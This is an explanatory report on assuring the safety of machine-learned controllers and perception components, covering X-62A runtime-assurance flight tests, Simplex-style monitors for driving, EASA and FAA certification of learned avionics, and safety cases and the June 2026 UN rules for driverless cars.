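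The aircraft already had a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. According to The Air Current, the system disconnects the experimental controller when the jet approaches a limit, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the Air Force's test pilot school, said that after a trip things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. He rated every flight with the learned controllers as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

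The flights began in December 2022. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency that ran the programme with the Air Force, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights in under a year, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Few certified aircraft programmes could change that quickly. In the dogfights of September 2023, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI.

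These flights show that engineers can test unproven controllers without much extra risk. They are weaker evidence for aircraft with nobody on board, because the final backup was a trained pilot. The newer test aircraft also keep a pilot as the final backup. DARPA (2026) describes an AI agent flying a standard F-16 with an added control kit, where the pilot can flip a switch to take over.

Abrupt handovers also interrupt the mission, so researchers have tried to make them gradual. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two commands:

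command = (1 − λ) × requested + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the margin left before the edge of the safe set, and β sets how early the backup begins to act. If β is 0.5, the backup has less than 1% of the control at a margin of 10, 61% at a margin of 1, and all of it at a margin of zero.

A September 2024 flight test of this approach on the X-62A put a human pilot in the role of the untrusted controller. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft passed all 14 tests, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. In the simplified equations behind the design, limiting the command is enough to prevent any overshoot, but the real aircraft responded differently. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier put a neural network in the pilot's role in a simulation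 of the same jet. It concludes that developing suitable backups still needs significant research.

### When the controller and monitor fail together

A monitor that sometimes fails can still provide strong protection if its failures are unrelated to the controller's. Suppose the controller issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous situations. If these failures are independent, an unsafe command gets through once in 100,000 hours, or 10^-5 per hour.

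But suppose testers measured the 1% over normal driving, in which fog is rare, and the network makes half its unsafe requests in fog.

| | Share of driving time | Share of unsafe requests | Dangerous situations the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| Clear weather | 96% | 50% | 0.2% |

The monitor's miss rate is 1% averaged over driving time, as the testers found, but about 10% averaged over the moments when the network makes unsafe requests. Unsafe commands therefore get through about once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as they would at a 1% miss rate. Both parts could have passed their own tests with accurate figures. Testers have to measure how often the monitor misses the unsafe requests that this network makes, and repeat the measurement when a new version of the network fails in different conditions.

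Testing alone cannot justify a very low combined rate either. If the network makes one unsafe request per 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup can fail on at most one in a million of those requests to meet the aviation target of one catastrophe per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three million unsafe requests without a failure, which the network would need three billion hours to produce. Testers can generate such requests faster in a simulator, but the simulator may not be realistic. A proof that the monitor is correct is stronger evidence, and the monitor has to be simple to make such a proof feasible.

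### Monitors that need to see

The braking monitor is simple because it receives the distance to the truck as a number. If that number comes from a learned detector and the detector misses the truck, the network commands full speed. The monitor correctly calculates from this faulty input that the road is clear, so it does not intervene and the car crashes.

The X-62A can measure its height, speed and g-force with conventional instruments, so this problem doesn't affect most of its limits. The problem becomes more serious as aircraft take on tasks that depend on perception. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents flew the X-62A through 27 interceptions of other aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor.

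One solution is to give the monitor a simpler way to detect obstacles. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional program that groups the measured points into obstacles. Engineers can prove that the program will find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. If that guarantee covers the smallest obstacle that matters at distances up to 60 metres, the car in the braking example can safely drive at up to 24 metres per second (86 km/h). The program cannot tell what an obstacle is or whether it is in the car's way, so the car also stops for obstacles it would have passed safely.

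*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these needless stops by letting the monitor use one output of the learned system, the position of the lane markings. Safety standards normally prohibit this. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Before overriding the learned planner, the monitor can also send it the obstacle's position and let it propose a new path.

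The researchers tested the use of lane markings in a driving simulator with the TransFuser++ network. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each case ten times.

| | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
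| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Average time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

No car with a monitor completed the route when the obstacle was in its lane, partly because the researchers ended each run once the car stopped. TransFuser++ cannot accept an obstacle's position from the monitor, so they tested replanning in another simulator with a different planner. The car replanned in time and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

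These were small tests in clear weather. The safety guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car crossing a junction.

Bansal and colleagues also require independence, by which they mean that the monitor may use a learned output only if that output neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition, and they argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But lane and obstacle detection use the same network and the same sensors, so fog or glare could spoil both at once. If the network misses a stopped truck and also puts the lane marking on the wrong side of it, Synergistic Simplex may only release the accelerator where Perception Simplex would have braked. The researchers calculate that the risk in such a double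 failure is at least as high as with Perception Simplex and no higher than with the network alone, and their guarantee does not cover it.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another option is a monitor that detects when an input is unlike the training data and switches to the backup. Many networks already output a confidence score, and the simplest detectors raise an alarm when it is low. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence in conditions absent from its training data, and that a score from the same network is subject to all the same gaps. They cite research which found that uncertainty estimates get worse under distribution shift, which is when the monitor needs them most. They work for a company that sells an alternative, but their objection also follows from how training works, because the training data contains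 no information about how to score inputs that are missing from it.

A separate detector can compare each input with the training data directly. The program that Christensen and colleagues used to derive an ODD from recordings does this for a few numbers, such as heights and speeds, but it rejected roughly half of the valid states. A car that switched to its backup that often would be useless, and a camera image contains thousands of times as many numbers.

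Researchers often report a detector's false alarm rate at the setting where it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Even a rate of 5% would be too high for driving. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the detector would wrongly flag 1,800 of them. Requiring several flagged pictures in a row would reduce alarms but delay the response, and a car moving at 20 metres per second would have 20 metres less to stop in for each second of delay.

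A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also flag harmless inputs and miss dangerous ones. A truck with a new advert on its side may be unfamiliar but easy for the network to recognise. Wheelchair users who appear in the training images without labels would be classed as familiar, even if the network fails to recognise them. Such a detector can help with gaps in the data but not with errors in it.

### False alarms and missing fallbacks

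Every monitor has to trade missed dangers against false alarms. If a braking monitor gives a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 and checks ten times a second, the car will brake without cause three or four times an hour. Cars behind may hit it, and passengers or operators will want to turn the monitor off. Even a much better monitor, with one false alarm in 100 hours, would produce ten false alarms for each unsafe request if the network makes one such request in 1,000 hours.

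Designers must also decide when to return control to the network. If they return it as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe set, control may jump back and forth between the network and the backup. A stricter condition keeps the vehicle under the less capable backup for longer. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most driving monitors cover collisions, road edges and whether a manoeuvre is feasible, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

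Some situations have no safe fallback. A car can reasonably stop in a quiet street but not on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, so its backup controller must also be able to land it. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients request their own painkillers, where the patient is the unverified controller. Refusing a dose is a safe fallback, because pain is less dangerous than an overdose. An insulin pump has no equally simple fallback, because too little insulin can also kill.

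The method does not work for a network that reads medical scans, because engineers have no simple verified program that could recognise a wrong diagnosis and replace it with a safe one.

### Should driving software have explicit guardrails?

Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport automation for over 50 years, argues for mandatory guardrails in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*. He calculates that US drivers have one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours and one injury crash in about 61,000 hours, a level of reliability he considers extremely hard to achieve with complex software. The public and regulators will need evidence that they can check and understand. Shladover concludes that driving software that uses machine learning must also contain explicit rules. He also wants cars to be unable to operate where nobody has shown them to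 be safe.

Developers of end-to-end driving models, in which one network turns sensor data into a driving path or controls, can reply that hand-written rules bring back the problem that learning solved. Nobody can write rules for every street, and a rule that is right in most places will sometimes be wrong. Grosvenor and colleagues, who favour explicit rules, accept that rule-based systems become brittle when conditions differ from what their designers expected. The Synergistic Simplex results also partly support these developers. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the network alone passed it safely every time, while the car with the older monitor stopped in nine runs out of ten.

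However, developers can add a guardrail and still keep an end-to-end model. Bansal and colleagues added a monitor to one such model, TransFuser++, without changing the network. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a given rule prevents more harm than it causes, and the answer depends on how good the network is. Suppose a guardrail stops 90% of a network's unsafe commands but also brakes needlessly once in 100 hours, and 1% of those needless stops lead to a rear-end collision. That adds ten collisions per 100,000 hours. If the network issues 100 unsafe commands in that time, the guardrail blocks 90 of them and is clearly worth having. If a better network issues only ten, the guardrail blocks nine and still causes ten collisions. It may still be worthwhile, because a rear-end collision is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian, but as networks improve, guardrails will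 need fewer false alarms to be worth using.

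## How does aviation propose to certify a learned component?

A guardrail needs a simpler system that can take over, and some learned components have none. If no hand-written program can spot other aircraft as well as a neural network that uses camera images, the certification authority has to judge the network itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the two leading authorities differ. EASA began with roadmaps and general guidance, which it wanted in place before approving any products. The FAA started slightly later, around 2022, and prefers to work out what evidence is needed one product at a time and standardise afterwards.

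### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw the development of a conventional aircraft system as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA adds another V for learning, making a W. The first half of the W ends with a verified model on the developer's own computers. In the second half, engineers turn that model into software or hardware for the aircraft and verify it again.

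| Stage | What the applicant produces | Closest equivalent for a hand-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Performance targets, ODD, data quality requirements | High-level requirements |
| Data management | Training, validation and test sets | Low-level requirements |
| Training | A frozen model and a record of how it was made | Source code |
| Verification of the trained model | Results on test data, stability, robustness | Requirements-based tests |
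| Implementation | A version for the aircraft's computer | Compiled code |
| Verification on the target hardware | The same tests on that computer, then with real sensors | Tests of the installed program |

EASA proposes an approach called learning assurance, in which the applicant (the company seeking approval) has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model handles new and difficult inputs. There are 46 objectives for requirements, data, learning and implementation, in addition to DO-178C, which still applies to the code that runs the model.

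### Requirements and data

Suppose an applicant is developing a network that finds the runway in camera images, for a landing system that must work in visibility of five kilometres or more. The network's more detailed ODD starts with the same range. If the network performs poorly in visibility below eight kilometres, EASA lets the applicant narrow the ODD to eight or more, but the landing system must then work without the network between five and eight. Occasionally the applicant may make a range wider than the system needs, to improve the network's performance. Experts review the ranges and how they depend on each other.

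A narrower ODD makes every later objective easier to meet but makes the monitor more important. The requirements must therefore cover how the system will detect that it has left the ODD or received an unfamiliar input.

The applicant also writes data quality requirements. These state where the data may come from, how annotators should label it, how accurate and detailed it must be, and how the applicant will protect it from corruption. They also state how complete and representative the data must be, and how independent the test set must be from the data used in training. EASA may accept some overlap between the sets for a component of low criticality, but not for a more critical one.

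To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the examples in each. Six parameters with ten ranges each give a million boxes, so 100,000 images leave at least 90% of them empty. The applicant then has to argue that the empty boxes don't matter, collect more images, or fill the gaps with altered or synthetic ones.

Representativeness concerns proportions. Suppose the applicant expects 60% of landings in daylight, 30% at dusk and 10% at night, and a test set of 1,000 independent landings contains 640, 290 and 70. The chi-square test, one of several that EASA mentions, adds up the squared differences from the expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

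40²/600 + 10²/300 + 30²/100 = 12.0

If the landings came from the expected mix, chance would produce a figure this high only about once in 400 samples. The test set therefore has too few night landings.

Both checks depend on someone recording the conditions for each image. EASA accepts that these conditions may not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can list every possible background. It points to an alternative from a joint project with the avionics company Daedalean, in which a separate program estimates how likely a dataset is to have come from the intended conditions. The program should give high values for suitable data and low values for unsuitable data, and neither kind needs labels. But engineers can test it only on unsuitable data they thought to collect.

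The applicant must be able to trace each dataset to its source and repeat every step that changed it. An applicant that uses open data, or buys images under contract, may start its detailed records at a later stage, such as delivery, if it explains how others managed the data before then. A company could therefore use a supplier's images without witnessing their collection, but it could not give the required explanation if the supplier treated the data's whole history as a trade secret.

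### Training and the promised error rate

Before training, the applicant records its choice of network and learning algorithm, how it will set the starting weights, and what performance it expects. EASA does not accept models that keep learning in service.

The applicant must also give a quantifiable generalisation bound, a limit on the model's error in operation. EASA concedes that bounds from learning theory are often too loose for large neural networks, and for now it suggests calculating a bound from a large, separate test set. This bound is only as reliable as the earlier evidence that the data are representative.

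EASA also wants evidence that training gives repeatable results. An applicant could train the runway network ten times from different random weights, or with a few labels changed, and compare the results. If nine versions miss 1% of runways and the tenth misses 4%, the good result depended partly on luck. Testing the finished model would not show this, and only a company that controls the training can run the comparison.

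### Testing the trained model

The applicant then measures the model's performance on the test set and checks the results against each requirement. Two further objectives, stability and robustness, cover disturbances. For stability, the model should keep giving acceptable outputs throughout the ODD under the small variations expected in service, such as sensor noise. For robustness, testers try snow, fog and other extremes within the ODD, then inputs from outside it, then adversarial examples.

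EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness, but notes that they are limited to local evaluations. It suggests using them to search for inputs on which the model fails, which the applicant can add to the training data. Retraining on this data improves the model but doesn't prove anything about inputs the search missed.

EASA also says that performance tests should cover at least all pairs of ODD parameters. An applicant can do this with relatively few tests by using a covering array, and could test many more combinations with a good simulator.

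### Moving the model to the aircraft

A model usually needs changes before it can run on an aircraft's computer. Engineers remove the parts used only for training and may store the weights with fewer digits. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and engineers round its weights from 32 bits to 8. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the 256 available values are about 0.008 apart, so each weight can be wrong by up to 0.004. Most of these errors typically cancel, leaving an error of about 0.07 in the total, but in the worst case they add up to about 4.

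EASA requires the applicant to return to the learning stage for any change that affects the model's behaviour, and to verify the altered model there. Changes made during implementation must preserve the model's behaviour within tolerances the applicant set in advance.

The applicant then repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model, first on the target computer and then with the component connected to the sensors and other systems it works with. This catches differences in arithmetic between the target computer and the one used for the earlier tests. Graphics processors remain a problem because their parts can interfere with each other in complex ways and their timing can vary. EASA says its existing hardware guidance does not cover them.

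Finally, the applicant reviews whether the test data covered the whole ODD and whether the tests addressed every requirement. In EASA's scheme, this review replaces structural coverage as evidence that the component has no unintended behaviour. It is weaker evidence, because a review of the ODD can only reveal missing tests for conditions that somebody listed.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA's objectives specify what an applicant must achieve but mostly don't prescribe how, so EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the project, and Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They studied generalisation, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data.

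The project's interim findings shaped the 2024 concept paper. EASA concluded from them that applicants must assess the completeness of their data case by case, with several methods, and that most cases need extensive work and expert judgement. One of the methods, principal component analysis, reduces each example to two or three numbers that preserve as much of the variation in the data as possible. Engineers plot the results and look for clusters and empty areas. An empty area may mean that the data lack some kind of example. A plot with no empty areas is less informative, because a small object, such as a vehicle on a distant runway, changes few pixels and hardly moves an image's position on the plot.

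Another method measures entropy, roughly how much information an example contains, and can identify regions of the data so complex that the dataset probably has too few examples of them. A third compares two datasets item by item, which can show whether the test set resembles the training set. This comparison can reveal mistakes in how the developer divided the data, but two similar sets can still lack the same conditions.

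In their final report, Galibert and colleagues found no tool that could replace the experts. Two years later, Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center still considered it an open question how to meet the objectives, because EASA does not specify tools or processes. An applicant can follow every stage of the W and still not know in advance whether EASA will consider its data complete enough.

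### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA already applies its concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for a product when the ordinary rules do not cover a new feature. Formal rules are coming because, under the EU's AI Act, aviation law must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10 on data.

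EASA classifies applications by the role of the human, separately from the DAL. A Level 1 system assists people, a Level 2 system decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no real-time human intervention (EASA, 2026).

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 |
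| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposed rules | Levels 1 and 2, general requirements | Published 10 November 2025, comments closed March 2026 |
| EASA's second set of proposed rules | Requirements for each area of aviation | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Proposed 3 June 2026, comments closed 12 August |
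| ED-324 / ARP6983, industry standard | Offline supervised learning, DAL C and below | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA's notice of proposed amendment (NPA) covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves other techniques for later, according to the EASA announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Ryan reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. On 5 December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still described Issue 3 as proposed.

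The draft standard, written by the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee that produced the industry's gap analysis, also follows a W-shaped process. It matters because regulators on both sides of the Atlantic could accept it, as they accept DO-178C. In August 2025, the two organizations were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

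Once the standard is published, applicants will not be able to use it for the most critical components, those the safety assessment places above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not accept learned components at those levels at first. The level C limit is close to the point where failure-free testing becomes impractical.

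The committee has also deferred controllers trained by reinforcement learning to a planned second issue, and EUROCAE expects to publish a study of the gaps in June 2027. Until then, developers of these controllers have only EASA's proposed Issue 3 to work from.

### Should regulators judge the process or the model?

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's more basic concern about the draft standard is that the committee puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that will fly. The FAA asks for evidence that the deployed system meets requirements based on its six characteristics, each of which is hard to establish for a camera network.

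| Characteristic | What the applicant has to establish | Main difficulty for a camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Wrong labels can make wrong outputs look right |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its ODD | Nobody can list every input outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use | The test images must resemble those in use |
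| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the outputs are | Confidence scores become less reliable in new conditions |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Proofs cover only very small changes |
| Data completeness | That the data cover all valid inputs | No tool measures this clearly |

The FAA's concern is reasonable because two teams can follow the same process with equal care and produce models of different quality. Records of reviews and meetings would not show which model was better. DO-178C also relies heavily on process, but it has a service record of decades, and learned components have no comparable record.

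There is also a good argument for EASA's approach. Tests of a finished model cannot find very rare failures, and any fault in the test data affects their results. If the annotators left wheelchair users out of both the training labels and the test labels, the model's score would not fall, but a review of the labelling instructions might reveal the omission.

The two positions are more similar than they look. EASA requires tests of the final model on the aircraft's own hardware, and these would supply much of the evidence for the FAA's first five characteristics. The committee told the FAA in 2025 that its draft takes a "performance-based approach". The two sides disagree mostly about how much a good development record should count when test results leave doubt.

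An applicant cannot ignore the data under the FAA's list either. Data completeness is one of the six items because, as the FAA's definition explains, the data define the model's intended behaviour. Precision also depends on the data, since it compares the model's outputs with those in the dataset. A company that cannot examine its training data therefore has a problem with both regulators, though it may be able to satisfy the FAA with other data that cover the same inputs.

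Companies that sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They recommend that the authorities use their existing safety agreement to accept each other's findings, and run some certification projects together.

### The first applications

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA plans to gain experience by starting with models that do not change after deployment and with functions where a mistake matters little. It prefers to use existing rules wherever they work. For anything new, the FAA and the applicant agree on how that project will show compliance and record the method in a document called an issue paper.

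The clearest example is Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, a small network that recommends an altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a function at level D so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. Collins set out that evidence in a white paper, and the two then agreed on a method of compliance. The resulting issue paper covers several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The network was a small part of a larger program, but that did not exempt Collins from the usual requirements.

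The adviser avoids the hardest problems because its inputs are numbers, so engineers can check how well the data cover their ranges, and because the older algorithm can supply the right answers. EASA calls networks that imitate a more exact calculation "surrogate models" and treats them as a special case. It allows their test data to come entirely from that calculation, but asks the applicant to establish how accurate the calculation is and to deal with the extra uncertainty that the network adds. This is manageable for an altitude recommendation, but a camera network has no such calculation to imitate.

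Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Technical University of Munich studied a perception task, reading airport signs in camera images. They first argued that a learned system of low criticality can meet all the objectives of existing standards, given certain assumptions about how developers train it. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) then extended the design to level C by using two different networks for the same task. Engineers already use this kind of redundancy to reach a higher level with conventional equipment, where they can often argue that the two parts fail independently.

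That argument is harder to make for two networks, and regulators may not give credit for it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the assurance level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. The study shows how a company might assemble the evidence for a perception system, but no authority has certified an aircraft product based on it.

PilotEye would be a harder case than the cruise-level adviser, because it is a commercial product that depends on perception. Daedalean developed it with the avionics maker Avidyne to detect other aircraft visually and warn the pilot. AINonline's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA were jointly reviewing PilotEye at level C, had completed two of four planned audits, and were expected to finish by the end of 2025. That October, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no authority had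 yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

The deadline has passed, and neither regulator appears to have announced an approval, so there is still no public example of a perception network that has passed the whole process at level C. The delay does not show that PilotEye failed its audits, because the regulators were testing their own methods on it at the same time. Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January for 180 million Swiss francs, and said that Daedalean would continue its civil work while speeding up Destinus's development of AI for defence.

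### What could an applicant show for a pretrained model?

In all these projects, a company trained its own network. Many developers would rather start with a model that someone else has trained, and EASA treats this case differently depending on whether the applicant changes the model.

If the applicant uses a bought or open model unchanged, EASA applies its data objectives only to the test set, which the applicant must prepare. For training objectives, the applicant may rely on the supplier's documents. If those documents are inadequate, the objectives apply in full, and the applicant may have no way to meet them.

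| Evidence | Can the applicant produce it without the supplier's help? |
|---|---|
| A complete and representative test set | Yes, as far as anyone can |
| Performance, stability and robustness on the aircraft's computer | Yes |
| A generalisation bound | Yes, from a large test set |
| Proof that the test set shares nothing with the training data | Only with newly collected data |
| Repeatability of training | No |
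| Completeness of the training data | No |
| Deactivation of unused functions | No established method |

EASA wants a test set that contains none of the training examples, but an applicant cannot check this without knowing what data the supplier used. A public collection of runway images may well have been part of the training data, in which case the model's score on it would be too high. The applicant can avoid this problem by collecting its own images after the supplier releases the frozen model, because the model cannot have been trained on them.

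EASA's requirement to deactivate unused functions suits ordinary software much better than neural networks. If a bought detector recognises 80 kinds of object and the aircraft needs only one, engineers can discard the other 79 scores, but the weights that produce them also help to produce the remaining one. The applicant can show that no other output reaches the rest of the aircraft, but not that the network has stopped computing the functions the aircraft doesn't use.

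If the applicant fine-tunes the model, EASA calls this transfer learning and applies all its training objectives to the new work. The applicant can document its own images, repeat the fine-tuning from different random choices, and test the result. EASA also asks for a functional analysis of the original model and careful control of its version and documents. Developers often leave the early layers unchanged because these detect general features such as edges and colours, so some weights in the finished component still come from data the applicant has never seen.

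EASA says that a supplier's documents should suit the assurance level, but it does not specify how thorough they must be. At level D, a description of the data and a strong set of new tests might be enough, especially if the pilot can easily check the output. At level C, the applicant would probably need a contract that lets it or the authority examine the supplier's records. An open model whose makers published only the final weights comes with no such contract, so an applicant using one would have to rely almost entirely on tests.

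## How are learned driving systems approved?

Aviation authorities give applicants a long list of objectives, but regulators of driverless cars are moving towards letting the maker decide how to show that its car is safe. The maker sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

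### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim that someone could disprove, such as "on city streets, at up to 50 km/h, the car brakes in time for any pedestrian in its path". The maker then presents evidence, which is whatever it has measured, proved or reviewed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the maker has run 3,000 tests with a pedestrian dummy and the car stopped every time. By the rule of three, the maker can be 95% confident that the car fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 such tests. To extend this result to real pedestrians, the maker has to argue that the detector responds to people as it does to the dummy and that the tests resemble city streets, and a reviewer can reject that argument even after accepting all the test results.

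Most claims about a whole car are too broad to support directly, so the maker splits each one into smaller claims about parts such as the detector and the brakes. The maker then argues that these are enough to establish the larger claim.

Counter-evidence is anything that weakens a claim, including a failed test, a crash or a reason to doubt an assumption. A sound safety case records it and explains what the engineers did in response.

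### A pedestrian detector, stage by stage

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, each producing evidence and part of the safety argument.

A car travelling at 50 km/h, with the same brakes and reaction time as in the earlier braking example, needs 23 metres to stop. If its camera can first show a pedestrian clearly at 30 metres, the car has 7 metres, or half a second, to detect the person. A camera that takes ten pictures a second will take five in that time.

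The engineers require that the detector miss a pedestrian in all five pictures of an approach at most once in 10,000 approaches. They set the requirement for the whole approach because consecutive pictures are not independent. If they were, a detector with a 10% chance of missing the pedestrian in each picture would miss all five once in 100,000 approaches.

| AMLAS stage | Claim for the pedestrian detector | Typical evidence | Does it depend on the training data? |
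|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The car is safe if the detector reports pedestrians before they are 23 metres away | Hazard analysis, braking tests, ODD | No |
| 2. Requirements | One miss in 10,000 approaches is rare enough, in every light and pose listed | Expert review, simulation | No |
| 3. Data management | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Counts for each condition, label audits, records of sources | Entirely |
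| 4. Model learning | The developers trained a suitable model, and it meets the requirements on their own test data | Training records, internal test results | Yes |
| 5. Model verification | The model meets the requirements on data its developers did not use | Separate test set, proofs where possible | Partly, to show that the test set is separate |
| 6. Deployment | The detector works as well in the car, and the car copes with its errors | Tests in the car, run-time monitor | Partly, if the monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data |

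A carmaker that buys the detector can complete stages 1 and 2 alone and collect a new test set for stage 5. Only the supplier can provide the evidence for stages 3 and 4. Without that evidence, the carmaker has to rely on about 30,000 approaches without a miss.

Suppose a tester finds that the detector misses 30% of wheelchair users at night, who make up one in 50,000 pedestrians. This adds only 0.06 misses per 10,000 approaches, so the detector can still meet its overall requirement. The finding is still counter-evidence, because the claim was about any pedestrian. The maker could add examples and retrain, fit a second kind of sensor, or exclude night driving from the ODD. It should also add a separate requirement for wheelchair users, because the overall miss rate will never show whether the repair worked.

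### What the industry standards add

Car companies have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a software bug. A detector may overlook a pedestrian without such a malfunction, because its software ran exactly as intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a working system and from foreseeable misuse. Engineers who follow it must find the conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun on a wet road. They must then reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones.

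ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and is the closest of these standards to AMLAS. It addresses the component's safety requirements, the preparation and checking of datasets, and the argument that links the results to the vehicle's safety.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. It contains long lists of hazards and weaknesses that the safety case has to address. A maker that thinks an item does not apply must give a reason, which makes omissions easier to spot. The standard also calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

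### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It adopted two similar texts because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members generally approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China.

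GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the global version requires of a maker:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding hazards, approving releases and learning from incidents
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the system can safely do all of the driving
- monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use.

Under new global rules, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and makers must show that their simulators are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Makers must argue that the system meets this standard rather than meet a set score. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft rules contain no single performance threshold. Japan's representative, who co-chaired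 the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely less on strict pass-fail tests than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records.

The authority's main powers are to audit and to test. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators are expected to audit the maker's analysis of driving scenarios to check that it covers all reasonably foreseeable conditions, and they can also run confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let assessors choose these tests with the system's design and the maker's safety claims in mind. The tests could be inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it, and some could be simulated. If a car crashes during testing, the maker would have to find the cause and, if the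 driving system contributed, show that the problem is fixed.

The summaries and meeting records don't list training data or a network's weights among the things a maker must hand over, though an auditor could still request them during an audit. The auditor has good reason to ask for the records behind the data if the maker uses the data's quality to support a claim, but may have much less reason if the maker relies on road tests and simulation.

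A separate UN group is still drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles, which it plans to submit in June 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft covers the risks in training and data management and suggests that existing rules may need review.

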